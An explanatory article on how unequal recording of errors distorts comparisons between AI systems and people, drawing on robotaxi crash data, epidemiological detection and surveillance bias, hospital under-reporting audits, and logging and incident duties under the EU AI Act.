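# How unequal recording of AI and human errors distorts comparisons, oversight and deployment decisions

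## How can unequal recording mislead a comparison of error rates?

Companies, regulators and researchers often compare AI systems with people by their error rates, such as crashes per mile, faults per change to a program, or mistakes per clinical note. Nearly all of these rates come from records, which include an error only if a person or a monitoring system notices it and records it. AI systems often produce full logs, and their operators often have to follow special reporting rules, while many human errors are never written down. A comparison of recorded errors can therefore make an AI system look worse than people who do the same work, even if it errs less often. In other settings, AI errors are harder to notice than human ones, and the comparison can make the AI system look better than people even if it errs more often. Epidemiologists, who study patterns of disease in populations, met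 the same problem in medical data, and most of the terms for it come from their field.

Between July and November 2025, Tesla reported nine crashes at its small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* compared those crashes with roughly 500,000 miles of driving, a rate of one crash every 55,000 miles. American drivers have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so the robotaxis appeared to crash nine times as often. But many human crashes are never reported to the police. Electrek added an estimate of those, which raised the human rate to one crash every 200,000 miles. That change alone reduced the ratio from nine to a little under four.

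Tesla's list included a knock against a fixed object in a parking lot and a collision with an animal, which a private driver may well not mention to anyone. Futurism's *Room For Improvement* relays a later estimate of 14 robotaxi crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000, which is almost the same rate as in the first count. That is four times the rate for human drivers if, as Tesla states, the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. Unequal recording had more than doubled the gap, but the robotaxis still do worse on the fuller human counts, and the cars in the first count all carried a safety monitor who could step in to prevent a crash.

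### True rates, recorded rates and capture

The *true error rate* is the share of tasks that went wrong, or the number of errors per unit of activity, whether or not anyone noticed. The *recorded error rate* counts only the errors that somebody noticed and wrote down. The gap between the two depends mainly on the *capture rate*, the share of true errors that end up in the record. Electrek's two human figures imply a capture rate of 40% for crashes in police data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, similarly reports that around half of all crashes go unreported, compared with a third of crashes with injuries, so the capture rate depends on how bad the error was.

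A capture rate depends on how often people notice errors and how often they record the ones they notice. A driver who scrapes a bollard and drives off knows about the error but doesn't report it. A clinician who leaves an allergy out of a note may never find out. Both errors are missing from the statistics, which don't show whether a missing error went unnoticed or was noticed and not recorded.

Records also contain *false reports*, entries that count something as an error when it was not one. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the IIHS researchers had to throw out roughly 25% of reports of crashes involving automated vehicles because they were duplicates, had happened off public roads or were not true crashes. If a quarter of one side's entries are false and all of the other side's are correct, the false entries alone inflate the ratio of the first side's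 recorded error rate to the second's by a third.

Epidemiologists call it *detection bias* when two groups differ in how people look for or judge their outcomes. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, trace it to people knowing which treatment a patient received. In their diagram, a treatment may affect the true outcome, but it may also affect how often the patient sees a doctor and how closely the doctor looks. The data contain only the measured outcome, which depends on both, so an estimate of the treatment's effect mixes the change in health with the change in detection. The same diagram fits a comparison of error rates if the "treatment" is whether a human or an AI did the work.

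Núñez and Matthews regard detection bias as more often the result of an expected and appropriate change in behaviour, so it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. In one study they cite, people who started statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, had more diagnoses of diabetes than people who did not. Patients on a new drug may get more appointments and therefore more blood tests, and only a test will find early diabetes, because it has no symptoms. Some of the extra diagnoses may have been of diabetes that was present in both groups but found more often in people taking statins.

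*Ascertainment bias* is the wider distortion that arises when some cases are more likely than others to enter the data. Catalog of Bias' *Ascertainment bias* illustrates it with studies of bicycle helmets that drew on cyclists who had crashed. A cyclist with a cut lip may go to hospital only because they also hit their head, so most of the minor facial injuries in the data come from cyclists who also have head injuries. The sample therefore doesn't represent cyclists with facial injuries in general.

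*Surveillance bias* is detection bias that comes from looking more often. HealthExec's *JAMA commentary* quotes Elliott Haut and Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University: "the more you look, the more you find". *Surveillance Bias in Cancer Risk After Unrelated Medical Conditions* notes that many writers treat the term as a synonym for detection bias. The distinction is still useful because looking equally hard in two groups does not guarantee finding the same share of cases in each. For example, *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* points out that obese men tend to have larger prostates, so biopsies find fewer of their cancers even when doctors look just as hard.

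The bias can also look like a real change over time. Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero (2023), in *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer*, describe how recorded cases of prostate cancer in the United States rose sharply in the early 1990s, after doctors began to screen with a blood test, and fell after an official panel advised against routine screening in 2012. Deaths from the disease did not follow the same pattern. Someone who had only the recorded cases might have mistaken the rise for a real increase in the disease and looked for a carcinogen to explain it.

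### The arithmetic of a recorded rate

When each task either goes wrong or does not, the recorded rate follows from three quantities:

recorded rate = true rate × capture rate + (1 − true rate) × false-report rate

The left-hand product is the real errors that were recorded. The other term is correct work recorded as error, which equals the share of tasks that went right times the fraction of those tasks that are falsely reported as errors. For rates per mile or per hour, "one minus the true rate" has no meaning, so the last term becomes the number of false reports per mile or hour.

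If false reports are negligible, the last term drops out, and dividing the AI's recorded rate by the human one gives

recorded AI rate ÷ recorded human rate = (true AI rate ÷ true human rate) × (AI capture rate ÷ human capture rate)

Suppose that people and an AI system each carry out 10,000 similar tasks. The people get 4% of them wrong, which is 400 errors, and 14% of those errors reach the record. That leaves 56 entries, a recorded rate of 0.56%. The AI gets 2% wrong, or 200 errors, and 95% of them reach the record: 190 entries, a recorded rate of 1.9%. The AI makes half as many errors and looks 3.4 times worse. (The 14% comes from a federal review of incident reporting in American hospitals; the 95% is an assumption about a system that logs nearly everything it does.)

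The factor of 3.4 is the true ratio, one half, multiplied by the ratio of the capture rates, 95 to 14, or about 6.8. If the AI and the people were equally error-prone, the AI's error rate would appear about 6.8 times as high as theirs. To appear as good as the people, the AI would need a true error rate of about 0.6%, less than a sixth of theirs. If the capture rates were swapped, so that the record held 95% of human errors and 14% of the AI's, the AI would appear almost fourteen times as good as the people when it is in fact twice as good. A reader who has only the recorded rates cannot tell which side they favor.

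If there are no false reports, the true error rate is at least as high as the recorded one. Recorded rates of 0.56% for the people and 1.9% for the AI therefore show that the people err in at least 0.56% of tasks and the AI in at least 1.9%, but either could still err less often than the other. Ranking them requires independent evidence about their capture rates, the share of each one's errors that gets recorded.

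Even a low false-report rate can noticeably change the recorded error rates, because errors are usually rare and most work is sound. The table varies only the false-report rate and keeps the example's true error rates and capture rates.

| False-report rate | Human recorded rate | AI recorded rate | AI appears worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on either side | 0.56% | 1.90% | 3.4 |
| 0.1% on both sides | 0.66% | 2.00% | 3.0 |
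| 1% on both sides | 1.52% | 2.88% | 1.9 |
| 5% on both sides | 5.36% | 6.80% | 1.3 |
| 1% for the AI, none for humans | 0.56% | 2.88% | 5.1 |

Equal false-report rates push the ratio of recorded error rates towards one. At 1% on both sides, 63% of the entries against the people and 34% of those against the AI are spurious, so the two records look alike partly because both contain false reports at the same rate. If the true error rates were ten times lower, at 0.4% and 0.2%, the same false-report rate would account for 95% of the human entries and 84% of the AI's, and the apparent ratio would be 1.1. Comparing the records would then show almost nothing about who errs more. False reports on only one side make the original distortion worse, as when automatic alarms monitor the AI but nothing comparable monitors the people.

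### Blood clots and the hospitals that looked for them

Researchers have studied surveillance bias most closely in hospital statistics on blood clots. After major surgery, a clot may form in a deep vein, usually in the leg, and a piece of it may travel to the lungs and kill the patient. The two conditions are together called venous thromboembolism. The United States publishes clot rates as a measure of hospital quality. In the current definition, *PSI 12 Perioperative Pulmonary Embolism or Deep Vein Thrombosis Rate* from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the event is a diagnosis code for such a clot and the exposure is a surgical discharge of an adult. A clot seldom gets a code unless someone images it.

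Many deep vein clots cause no symptoms. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis*, the protocol of a trial in intensive care, cites a study in which injured patients had weekly ultrasound scans. Doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots the scans found. A hospital that scanned only when doctors suspected a clot would have found about one in seven of these clots.

Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, asked whether this distorted the published rates. They combined public quality data with hospital characteristics for 2,838 hospitals. They also examined claims to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, for 954,926 discharges after one of eleven major operations at 2,786 hospitals. The claims showed how often each hospital had used ultrasound,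 chest scans or lung scans to look for clots, and how many clots it had recorded. They adjusted the clot rates for the patients' risk.

The researchers predicted three signs of surveillance bias beforehand and found all three. First, preventive treatment did not lower the recorded clot rate. Hospitals that followed the prevention rules more closely had slightly higher rates, though the association was weak and explained only 4.2% of the variation. Second, hospitals with the marks of higher quality gave more preventive treatment but still recorded more clots. Those in the top quarter on a score of size, accreditations and quality initiatives gave preventive treatment in 95.5% of cases and recorded 6.4 clots per 1,000 patients, compared with 93.3% and 4.8 in the bottom quarter. Third, hospitals that did more imaging recorded more clots, and this difference was the largest. The quarter of hospitals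 that imaged least did 32 studies per 1,000 discharges and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000. The rate rose with each quarter, reaching 13.5 in the hospitals that imaged most, which did 167 studies per 1,000 discharges.

If patients in all these hospitals developed clots equally often, the hospitals that imaged least recorded at most 37% of their clots. Critics questioned that assumption. Doctors order scans for patients with swollen legs and shortness of breath, so a hospital with more clots will do more scans, and the association would appear even without any bias. The figures give some reason to doubt that this fully explains the association. The low-imaging hospitals recorded about one clot for every six imaging studies and the high-imaging hospitals one for every twelve, which is the pattern to expect if the high-imaging hospitals were scanning patients with weaker signs of a clot. This calculation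 is rough because the clot rates are risk-adjusted and the imaging rates are not.

Another objection to the 2013 study was that its clot counts and risk adjustment both relied on claims, which are filed to get bills paid. In *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), a team that overlapped with the first, repeated the analysis at 208 hospitals with outcomes from a clinical register of surgery. The risk-adjusted clot rate in the 30 days after an operation rose from 1.13% in the quarter of hospitals that imaged least to 1.92% in the quarter that imaged most. This was a 1.7-fold difference, compared with 2.7-fold in the 2013 study. No other hospital characteristic had a significant association with the clot rate. The two studies also covered different hospitals and patients, so the smaller difference does not show how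 much the claims data had distorted the first result.

*Evaluation of hospital factors associated with hospital postoperative venous thromboembolism imaging utilisation* (Chung, Ju and colleagues, 2014) concluded that how much a hospital scans depends mainly on non-clinical forces, including local market factors, rather than on how sick its patients are.

*Association Between Inpatient Surveillance and Venous Thromboembolism Rates After Hospital Discharge* (2015), a study from outside this group, covers 25,975 surgical patients at 79 hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Hospitals that scanned more recorded more clots during the stay (a correlation of 0.33) but had neither more nor fewer after discharge (0.03). Surveillance bias would produce this pattern if the extra clots would otherwise have gone unnoticed. However, hospitals that recorded more clots during the stay also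 had more after discharge, and based on this the study suggests that some hospitals may scan more because they see more clots. The evidence for this is limited, since only 114 patients had a clot after discharge and the association was of borderline significance, but it makes it hard to attribute the whole difference between hospitals to how much they scan.

Chen, Chan and Alligood reached a similarly guarded conclusion in their systematic review. Nine of the ten clot studies they found showed more diagnoses where there was more imaging. Six of the seven studies of injured patients and two of the three studies of surgical patients concluded that surveillance bias was present. However, the reviewers called the evidence in the surgical studies circumstantial and asked for more direct measurement. None of the hospital-level studies included a set of patients whom every hospital scanned in the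 same way, which would settle the question. Imaging habits probably explain a substantial part of the differences in recorded clots, but nobody has established how large a part.

The clot measure also produces false reports. *Clinical validation of the AHRQ postoperative venous thromboembolism patient safety indicator* (Henderson, Recktenwald and Reichley, 2009) found that it picked up nearly all true cases, but also a significant number of false ones. This kind of check tests how well codes match diagnoses, so it can't detect clots that nobody diagnosed. *The role of early venous duplex screening in improving patient safety indicator-12* (Surti, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the charts of patients the measure had flagged after they came to a large Los Angeles hospital for planned surgery, and found no evidence of a clot in 8.7% of them. Of the scans that flagged patients had before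 the operation, 10.7% already showed a clot, so the measure could count a clot against the hospital that the patient had before arriving.

### Exposure, difficulty and reporting thresholds

Two recorded rates can differ even when the capture rates are identical. The simplest cause is *exposure*, the amount of activity in which an error could have happened. Robotaxi companies in the United States must report crashes but do not have to report miles. IIHS counted 89 crashes of Waymo vehicles and 10 of Zoox vehicles that a driver would probably have reported to the police, but these counts don't show whose cars crash more per mile, because Zoox does not publish its mileage. Errors and exposure must also come from the same activity. Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 25 happened while a person supervised the automation, so dividing all 89 by the company's driverless miles would overstate the driverless crash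 rate by 39%.

Case difficulty is a separate problem from unequal recording because it changes the true error rate. Suppose an AI and a group of people are equally skilled, and each gets 1% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones wrong. If nine in ten of the AI's cases are easy, it errs in 1.9% of them. If half of the people's cases are hard, they err in 5.5%. Even with perfect records, the AI looks almost three times better, only because it received a larger share of easy cases. The clot researchers adjusted for patients' risk for this reason. Missy Cummings of George Mason University has raised the same objection to Waymo's comparisons with human drivers. Cummings told The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, that the company's cars have driven millions of miles in cities and very few on freeways.

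A *reporting threshold* is the smallest event that a rule or custom requires anyone to record. It determines what counts as an error, whereas capture is how many of those errors get recorded. Human drivers in the United States generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage. Until an amendment in 2025, robotaxi companies had to report far smaller events, and even scraping a car's undercarriage while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. Suppose a robotaxi fleet and a group of drivers each have 100 bumps, 20 of them above $1,000, and everyone reports exactly what the rules require. The fleet's record shows 100 crashes and the drivers' record shows 20. Both records are complete under their own rules, so the fivefold gap comes entirely from the different thresholds. A shared dollar threshold would not quite close the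 gap because, as IIHS observes, driverless cars carry expensive sensors, and a bump that is cheap to repair on an ordinary car can push a robotaxi over the limit.

Reporting rules also differ in which activities they cover. The Frisc reviewed Waymo's crash reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles for 2024 and 2025. It found reports involving a raccoon and a vacuum cleaner, but none for a six-car pile-up in January 2025 that killed a man and his dog. Waymo said that the state required crash reports only for test driving, and that most of its driving there was commercial service. A cat that a Waymo car ran over in San Francisco was also missing from the state's records but appeared in the federal records kept by NHTSA. A fleet's capture rate therefore depends on the record and its reporting rule, and can be high in federal records but low in a state's.

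Severity can affect both whether an event meets the threshold for recording and whether it is captured at all. Núñez and Matthews rank medical outcomes by how prone they are to detection bias, with death from any cause among the least prone and headache, fatigue and anxiety among the most. Studies of blood clots partly support this ranking. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19*, a pooled analysis, found that the share of patients who had a CT scan explained 69% of the variation between studies in the rate of lung clots of any size. It explained only 14% for clots outside the smallest branches of the lung's arteries, which was not statistically significant. With only sixteen studies, this is weak evidence that scanning made no difference to the recorded rate of larger clots, but the contrast is large.

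If one group has more recorded mild events than another but no more severe ones, that is a reason to suspect unequal recording. *Vaccines, Bias, and the Perils of Non-peer-reviewed Studies* applies this test to a study in which vaccinated children had more diagnoses than unvaccinated ones. The vaccinated children saw a doctor about seven times a year, and the unvaccinated children about twice. The vaccinated children had more diagnoses of common, mild conditions but not of rare, severe diseases such as cancer, which doctors tend to find even in children who seldom visit.

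Very serious events are rare, though, so a comparison that relies on them needs a lot of data. Phillip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told The Frisc that it would take 300 million miles without a death to be confident that a driverless fleet was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo had driven 127 million miles at the time.

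## How much human error goes unrecorded?

To measure a capture rate, investigators search for errors themselves, by reading files or watching people work, and then check how many of those errors appear in the organisation's own records. Several large health care studies have done this.

### Harm to patients in American hospitals

The 14% capture rate in the worked example comes from *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). The office, which audits federal health programmes, drew a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records for signs of harm, such as a diagnosis not present on admission. They passed 420 cases to doctors, who identified 302 events in which medical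 care had harmed a patient. The office then asked the 195 hospitals concerned whether each event was in an incident reporting system, where staff report things that went wrong. The hospitals answered for 293 events and had reports of 40.

Every hospital that answered had such a system, so a lack of reporting systems does not explain the low figure. Staff had reported every fall in the sample but only one of the 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. They had reported two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported ones included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

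The inspectors also asked the hospitals to explain each missing report. For 62% of all events, administrators thought that staff had not seen anything reportable. Their reasons included that there was no perceptible error (12% of all events), that the harm was an expected side effect (12%), and that the harm was slight or staff had already put it right (11%). Other events were not on the hospital's list of things to report (9%), were common (8%), or caused symptoms only after the patient had gone home (5%). Another 25% of events went unreported even though staff usually reported events of that kind. HHS OIG calculated that reporting all of those too would have raised the capture rate to only 38%.

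HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 patients. In 2023, 154 hospitals answered a survey about 266 of these events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%. HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%.

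Most news coverage compared the 49% with the 86% that hospitals had missed a decade earlier and called it an improvement. It probably is one, but the two figures differ in what they count. Depending on how the unclear events are classified, the capture rate in the later study is between 35% and 51%. The 2012 figure covers incident reporting systems, including specialised ones such as infection logs, while the 2025 figure also covers "other surveillance systems". Fierce Healthcare notes that hospitals had most often picked up the captured events through reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%). Many hospitals were already reviewing records at the time of the first study, according to 18 of the 34 administrators whom the inspectors interviewed. An event that such a review found, but that nobody entered as an incident, could count as missed in the first study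 and as captured in the second, so part of the rise may come from the wider definition. Gaps in memory and record-keeping could have lowered the capture rate in both studies, since hospitals were answering about two years after the events in the first and about five years after them in the second.

The reasons events went unrecorded hardly changed. Staff had not regarded 46% of the missed events as harm. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) adds that another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease. Hospitals did not record about one in six because doing so was not their standard practice. Definitions differed so much that an event reportable at one hospital "may not be considered reportable in another hospital", according to HHS OIG, quoted in TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*.

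Both studies measured harm, which can occur without error. For example, a patient can react badly to a drug that the doctor was right to prescribe. According to the companion memorandum, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), better care could have prevented 43% of the harm events in the 2018 sample. If staff report mistakes more readily than unavoidable complications, hospitals capture a larger share of errors than of harm. If 43% of the events in the 2008 sample were also preventable, hospitals captured at most about a third of preventable harm, compared with 14% of all harm. This upper limit assumes that all 40 reported events were preventable.

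Records outside the hospital contain even fewer of these events. According to the memorandum, hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 captured events to state authorities or the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, and they reported five. A researcher using state or CMS data would thus miss the events that hospitals never captured and most of the reportable ones that they did.

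### Medication errors in Australian hospitals

Two Australian studies counted errors directly, whether or not the errors hurt anyone, and looked for signs that staff had noticed them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015), in *What are incident reports telling us?*, audited 3,291 patient records at two teaching hospitals in Sydney for prescribing errors, such as a wrong drug or dose. They found 12,567 errors, of which about 15 (1.2 per 1,000) had incident reports.

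Most of these errors were minor, but the researchers classed 539 as clinically important, meaning likely to harm the patient. According to Macquarie University, where Westbrook works, staff had detected 118 of the 539, judging by patient records, and reported seven. Staff therefore noticed 22% of the important errors and reported 6% of those they noticed, which gives the capture rate of 1.3%. Reporting every error they noticed would have raised the capture rate to 22%, while noticing every error but still reporting only 6% would have raised it to 6%. Staff may have noticed more than 22%, since they could have spotted errors without noting them in the patient's record, but in that case they reported less than 6% of what they noticed.

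The team also watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses of medicine. They saw at least one clinical error, such as giving the wrong amount, in 27.4% of the doses, and rated the errors in 10.2% of the doses as clinically important. None of the errors had an incident report.

*Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach at two Australian children's hospitals between 2016 and 2020. An audit of 7,785 patient records found 11,302 clinical prescribing errors, of which 36 had an incident report. Staff had detected 580 of the 2,224 potentially serious errors (26%) and reported 25 (1.1%), much as in Sydney. Observers also recorded 2,883 clinical errors as nurses gave medicines to children. At least 144 of these were associated with actual harm, and again none had a report.

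Reports of administration errors may have been completely absent because these errors leave fewer traces than prescribing errors. A wrong prescription stays on the chart, where a pharmacist or another nurse may question it. A nurse who misreads a dose and gives too much may well sign for the correct amount, leaving no sign of the error on the chart. Both studies needed an observer in the room to find errors of this sort. An audit of records would miss them, and people who check work also overlook some of the errors that are in the file. True capture rates may therefore be lower than those calculated from an audit of records.

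Incident reports were also a poor guide to which hospital was safer. In the Sydney study, the hospital with more incident reports had fewer prescribing errors at audit. Two hospitals are too few to show that frequent reporting goes with safer care, but they do show that ranking hospitals by incident reports can put them in the wrong order. The children's hospitals had the same reporting rates, even though they differed in how many prescribing errors their staff detected.

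### Falls in nursing homes and errors in accounts

Nursing homes in the United States must file regular assessments of their residents, and the government website Care Compare uses them to publish each home's rate of falls with major injury. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* checked the assessments against hospitals' Medicare bills for treating residents after such falls. The homes had left out nearly 18,400 of 42,000 falls between July 2022 and June 2023, according to the *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025) from LTCCC, an advocacy group for people in long-term care.

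Staff are unlikely to have missed these falls, because the residents had major injuries and went to hospital, although a home may not always have learned the diagnosis. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported the falls that appeared in hospital bills. HHS OIG concluded that their low rates were probably due to unreported falls rather than fewer falls. A family that chose a home for its low published rate could therefore have picked one that was bad at reporting falls and no better at preventing them.

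The same method showed worse reporting by home health agencies. Slides on the study, published by LTCCC (2026), cite a 2023 check in which these agencies had not accurately reported 55% of major-injury falls.

Medicare cost reports offer a comparison from office work. Hospitals and other providers file these reports, and Medicare can reopen them to make corrections. *Medicare's Quality Check Caught Eight* (Afra, 2026) describes an HHS OIG audit from November 2026 that counted 234 reopenings because of errors. CMS's own quality process had identified eight of them, or 3.4%. This figure is not directly comparable to the hospital capture rates, because someone had already found the 234 errors, whereas the hospital studies began with a fresh search. If other errors are still undiscovered, the quality process caught an even smaller share of the total.

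### Why people leave errors out of the record

Many errors go unreported because the people who could report them never learn of them. In the Sydney audit, there was no sign that anyone had noticed 78% of the important prescribing errors. Delay makes this worse, because the people who made an error may no longer be seeing the patient when its consequences appear. *Paediatric Emergency Nurses’ Perception of Medication Errors* cites a Spanish study of a children's emergency department in which 57% of the patients' adverse events were discovered only at later check-ups.

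Events also go unrecorded when the people who see them do not think of them as errors. This was the most common explanation in both HHS OIG studies, and unclear rules are part of the cause. Administrators at the 34 hospitals with reported events said they expected staff to report any harm, but none of those hospitals kept a list of what staff had to report. Staff appear to have used their own definition, which covered only unusual events caused by a visible mistake and so excluded common complications.

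Other staff correct the problem and carry on without reporting it. In 2012, administrators said that 11% of all events went unreported because the harm was slight or already treated. Some hospitals in the later study said they did not investigate certain captured events because staff had immediately recognized the cause and fixed it. A nurse with other patients waiting may see a report on a solved problem as needless paperwork.

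When staff failed to report familiar kinds of events, administrators suspected that reporting took too much time or that each person assumed a colleague had done it. Staff may also doubt that a report will achieve anything. Mark Graban, who writes Lean Blog, thinks the 2025 findings reflect a sense of futility more than fear, and quotes a remark familiar from health care: "I'm not afraid to speak up. It's just not worth the effort." Hospitals' follow-up gives some support to that view. Of the 48 captured events for which HHS OIG had enough information to see what happened next, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11.

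However, neither HHS OIG study is good evidence that fear is unimportant. Hospitals gave the explanations years after the event, and an administrator is poorly placed to know that a nurse kept quiet to avoid blame and has little reason to volunteer it. OR Manager (2025), a trade publication for managers of operating theatres, lists a lack of psychological safety among the causes of under-reporting, along with unclear definitions and shortages of time and staff. Organisations have reasons to keep quiet too. HHS OIG notes that nursing homes may have a disincentive to report falls that would lower their published scores. A separate HHS OIG review, *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, found that hospitals were still unsure what legal protection they had when they shared information with outside safety bodies.

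### Why no single multiplier works

Hospitals captured 14% of harm events, so their recorded count would need to be multiplied by about seven, but this factor differs too much across the table to use the same one for every human error rate. The last column gives the number of errors or harmful events that investigators found for each one in the organisation's record.

| Source | Work and kind of event | Events found | Capture rate | Found per recorded event |
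|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG | US hospitals, harm to patients, 2008 | 293 | 14% | 7 |
| HHS OIG | US hospitals, harm to patients, 2018 | 266 | 35–51% | 2–3 |
| Westbrook and colleagues | Sydney hospitals, all prescribing errors | 12,567 | 0.12% | about 830 |
| Westbrook and colleagues | Sydney hospitals, clinically important prescribing errors | 539 | 1.3% | 77 |
| Li and colleagues | Children's hospitals, all clinical prescribing errors | 11,302 | 0.32% | 314 |
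| Li and colleagues | Children's hospitals, potentially serious prescribing errors | 2,224 | 1.1% | 89 |
| Li and colleagues | Children's hospitals, prescribing errors with actual harm | 40 | 10% | 10 |
| Li and colleagues | Children's hospitals, errors in giving medicines | 2,883 | 0% | none recorded |
| HHS OIG | US nursing homes, falls with major injury | about 42,000 | 57% | 1.8 |

Some of this spread comes from differences in severity. In the children's hospitals, the capture rate for prescribing errors rose from 0.32% overall to 1.1% for potentially serious errors and 10% for those that did harm. The last figure is based on four reports out of 40 errors (95% confidence interval 4% to 23%). The rate seems to have risen because staff reported more of the errors they detected, not because they detected more. They detected 26% of the potentially serious errors and 17.5% of the harmful ones,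 but of those they detected, they reported 4% of the potentially serious errors and four of the seven harmful ones. Police records of road crashes follow the same pattern.

The two HHS OIG hospital studies are an exception, as hospitals in both were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm. The samples contained only events that had already harmed a patient and needed treatment, so they could not show the jump in reporting from harmless slips to harmful ones. Within that range, reporting seems to have depended more on how conspicuous an event was than on how much harm it did. Falls are sudden and have an obvious cause, and staff reported every one. A fatal infection can be less conspicuous because it may develop over days in a patient who was already very ill.

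Underreporting also varies between workplaces, even for the same kind of event. The unreported share of serious nursing-home falls ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC, as LTCCC notes, and for-profit, chain-owned and larger homes omitted more falls than other homes. In the 2018 hospital sample, teaching hospitals missed more harm events than other hospitals. Aseeri, Banasser and colleagues (2020) likewise observe in *Evaluation of Medication Error Incident Reports at a Tertiary Care Hospital* that the number of voluntary reports varies greatly between institutions, depending on their safety culture.

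The human capture rate used in a comparison with AI can affect the result more than any plausible difference in skill. At the hospitals' capture rate of 14%, the AI system in the worked example would appear 6.8 times as error-prone as people who err equally often. That factor falls to 1.7 if the people record their errors as fully as nursing homes record serious falls, and rises to almost 800 at the rate for all prescribing errors in Sydney. The accuracy of a correction depends on how closely the errors used to estimate the capture rate match those being compared in type of work, severity and workplace.

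## When are AI errors recorded more completely than human ones, and when less?

The worked example used a capture rate of 95% for the AI, assuming that the system logs nearly everything it does. But a logged error is counted only when somebody reads the log and recognises the mistake. Some AI errors also go unrecorded for reasons that hardly affect human ones. The AI's capture rate can therefore be far above the human rate in one workplace and below it in another.

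### Logs and the people who read them

Software can record every input, output and action, with the time of each, at little cost. People leave such records only where their job requires paperwork, which is why the Australian researchers had to watch nurses to find wrong doses. If a program had chosen the doses, an investigator could have found the wrong ones in its log afterwards. Logs therefore help most with errors that leave no other trace.

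For a system with logs, the capture rate is a product of four shares:

capture rate = share of errors visible in the log × share of those that a reviewer reads × share of those that the reviewer recognises × share of those that the reviewer records

Suppose a company's log shows every error, but staff read only a random 2% of the entries and recognise and record half of the errors in them. The capture rate is 1%, slightly below the 1.3% for clinically important prescribing errors in Sydney. To reach 95%, staff would have to read nearly every entry and miss at most one error in twenty.

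The company can still estimate its error rate reasonably well if it divides the number of errors found by the number of tasks reviewed. In this example, that gives half the true rate, because reviewers miss half the errors. If it divides by the number of all tasks, it gets a hundredth of the true rate.

Automatic checks can cover the whole log, but they work best for failures with a recognisable form, such as a program that stops or an action that breaks a rule. They are less suited to catching wrong answers in good prose, which look much like right ones. The share of an AI system's errors that gets recorded may therefore be close to 100% for technical faults and close to zero for errors of judgement.

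Companies also differ in how hard they look for harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, considers tracking harm through AI companies' own disclosures, such as the number of accounts Anthropic bans. It warns that companies which invest more in detection find more violations. The same bias affected the figures from the hospitals that scanned more patients for blood clots.

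### Legal duties that apply only to AI

The EU AI Act will make some logging compulsory. Under its *Article 12*, systems classed as high-risk must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include some systems that screen job applicants and some that serve as safety components in regulated products. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act places no such duty on a recruiter who sorts applications by hand.

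The log may not have to include every input and output, since Article 12 requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short for errors that surface late, such as a tumour that nobody noticed on a scan until the patient returned a year later.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 an amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. According to the amendment's text on EUR-Lex, the reasons include delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to later units of the same type and model. Older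 systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. So for several years, the logs of many high-risk systems will depend on what their makers choose to keep.

The duty to report serious incidents follows a different timetable. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at most. This article still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats the duty as already applicable to AI in regulated products. For uses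 such as recruitment, it is unclear whether anyone has to report before December 2027.

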